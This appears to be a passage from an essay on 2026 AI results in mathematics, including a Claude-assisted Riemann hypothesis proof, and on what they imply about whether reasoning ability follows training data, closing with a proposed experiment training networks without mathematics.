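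In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the share of these zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. The company had originally asked Claude to settle the hypothesis itself. According to Scientific American, Claude directed 60 copies of itself to check ideas and went through 650 that failed, and its human supervisors did little more than encourage it. The mathematician James Maynard saw no way to prove the full hypothesis with these methods.

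Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, found with Claude by another route. In his announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he set out to combine two ideas that had worked together in a much simpler setting, and guided the search to the right counterpart of that setting. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him. The proof builds on an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used for an easier analogue of the problem. That argument relies on counting how many times something is zero, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The ideas from the simpler setting led Alpöge and Claude to try replacing the counting with a chain of theta lifts, a construction from number theory, and Claude suggested the chain's length.

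The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they confirmed it in a day. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as experts had already written it in Lean's mathematical library. Several independent checkers also accepted the proof, and two of them come with a proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

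Understanding of the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis has lagged behind certainty that it is correct. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems. Two days after the proof was announced, the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recalls Tao saying in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams thought it was too early to tell what other mathematicians would be able to take from the proof.

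How much credit Alpöge deserves is open to dispute. The American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026) that Claude could not have succeeded alone, and points to months of guidance by an exceptional mathematician. The August attempt is some evidence for this view, since Claude worked almost unaided and fell short of proving the hypothesis. But the two attempts were three months apart, and mathematicians made relevant advances in between. The unit distance result shows that a model can find an important proof without such a guide, though that problem was much easier.

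### What the systems had already read

These results are all new, but none of them shows an ability in a domain missing from the training data. OpenAI says its model was general-purpose and not trained specifically for mathematics. Understanding AI notes that such systems have learned from huge amounts of mathematics. Both statements are true, because a general-purpose model trains on nearly everything people have written, including textbooks and research papers.

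The right human comparison is therefore a mathematician who has read the whole mathematical literature. Wallace's question is how natural selection could have given people the ability to learn mathematics at all, not how it could have prepared that mathematician's ancestors for the unit distance problem in particular. The 2026 proofs do not show how a network never trained on mathematics would perform on it.

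They do count against a narrow version of Pope's claim that ability follows the data. No published proof had used number systems with many symmetries to beat Erdős's grid, and Tsimerman had dropped a similar idea before it led anywhere. The model linked deep results in algebraic number theory to a question in geometry and worked out the details. Pope could fairly reply that both subjects were in the data, but would then be conceding that a system can go far beyond its data by combining what it has learned, at least where it can tell a sound step from an unsound one.

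### Easy to check and hard to judge

Outside mathematics, the evidence is mixed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results people can verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*, August 2026) tested models on an open-ended task, judging research. They gave the models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for a human judge and 50 per cent for guessing. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would reach 60 per cent about one time in thirty. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two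 scored near chance and one scored below it, although models had become far better at mathematics in the meantime.

Experts often disagree about proposals, so their verdicts are a noisy standard. Still, a human judge beats the models by that standard, and the models' progress in mathematics did not help them judge proposals.

Marcus attributes the gap to tools. Lean can check each step of Claude's proofs, and its mathematical library has more than two million lines, written by people over many years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. He compares the Riemann proof to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess. The comparison goes too far, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the model that solved the unit distance problem was general-purpose.

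Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from the same proof. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Both men link the success to testing, but they disagree about how much of the world one can test.

### Which predictions fare best

The reply that foragers needed powerful reasoning predicts that a system's abilities follow the demands of its training. Models' uneven abilities fit this prediction well. They are strongest where reinforcement learning can check their answers, and the one thing they did poorly on in Wang's test has no automatic check.

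The evidence also supports the by-product reply, for a different reason. The Othello networks developed a compact way to represent the board when they could not memorise the games, and models that practised on games applied general habits of reasoning to mathematics. The unit distance proof applies well-known theorems in an area where nobody had used them before. We would expect these results if training builds general procedures that work beyond the training examples. The taxi network shows that training doesn't always do so.

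The evidence for rivalry is weaker. Self-play improved reasoning in *SPIRAL*, but the best evidence of rapidly rising ability comes from mathematics, where the model works on problems without an opponent. Companies publish little about how they train their strongest models, so competition may have played a larger part than outsiders can tell.

The courtship reply fits this evidence worst, because it predicts that wide-ranging ability requires judges who reward displays of intellect. People do rate models' answers during training, but models have improved most on tasks judged by programs, such as proof checkers, whose verdicts do not depend on charm.

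### Training a network without mathematics

All these comparisons are flawed because the models had seen mathematics. Researchers could fix this by deleting from a model's training text every page with sums, equations, accounts or measurements, along with all computer programs, which are full of arithmetic. They would keep stories, conversation and natural history, as well as the words for small numbers that most languages have.

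The filter would have to be very good. If a collection has ten billion pages and one in a hundred contains mathematics, a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of those pages still lets 100,000 through. Work by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues in 2025 suggests that the idea is practical. They removed text on dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models performed as well as others in general, but they showed little knowledge of the missing subject and were slow to learn it afterwards, even from hundreds of millions of words. The precedent is only partial, because a good reasoner can work out much of mathematics alone, whereas biology consists largely of facts that one has to be told.

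The experiment would compare four networks of the same size. One would train on all the text, one on the text without mathematics, and one on the text without another subject of similar size, such as law, to show the effect of training on less text. The fourth would have no training before the next step. Researchers would then train each network on the same short course in arithmetic and simple proof, and measure how much of the course it needed before it could solve kinds of problems the course had not covered.

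If the network trained without mathematics learned it nearly as fast as the one trained without law learned law, its general training would have given it a capacity it had never used, much like that of a forager's child. If it needed about as many lessons as the untrained network, mathematical ability would come from reading mathematics, which would fit Pope's argument. The researchers could also repeat the comparison with smaller networks or less varied text. If the by-product reply is right, the surplus should shrink as the text becomes less varied, because a network can do a few simple tasks without learning general procedures.

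The same network could test the other replies. Before the course, one copy could play varied games against itself, another could practise checkable tasks with no mathematics in them, such as finding a hidden object from clues, and a third could train on people's ratings of how clever its conversation was. The copy that then needed the fewest lessons would show which pressure best prepares a mind for mathematics.

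Even a clear result would leave one difference from human evolution. A network trained on human language learns from the products of minds that can already do mathematics, and if Chauncey Wright was right, every common noun contains the idea of a general rule. To remove that help as well, researchers would have to start with simulated creatures that hunt, trade and quarrel in an artificial world with no human text, and then try to teach their descendants to count.
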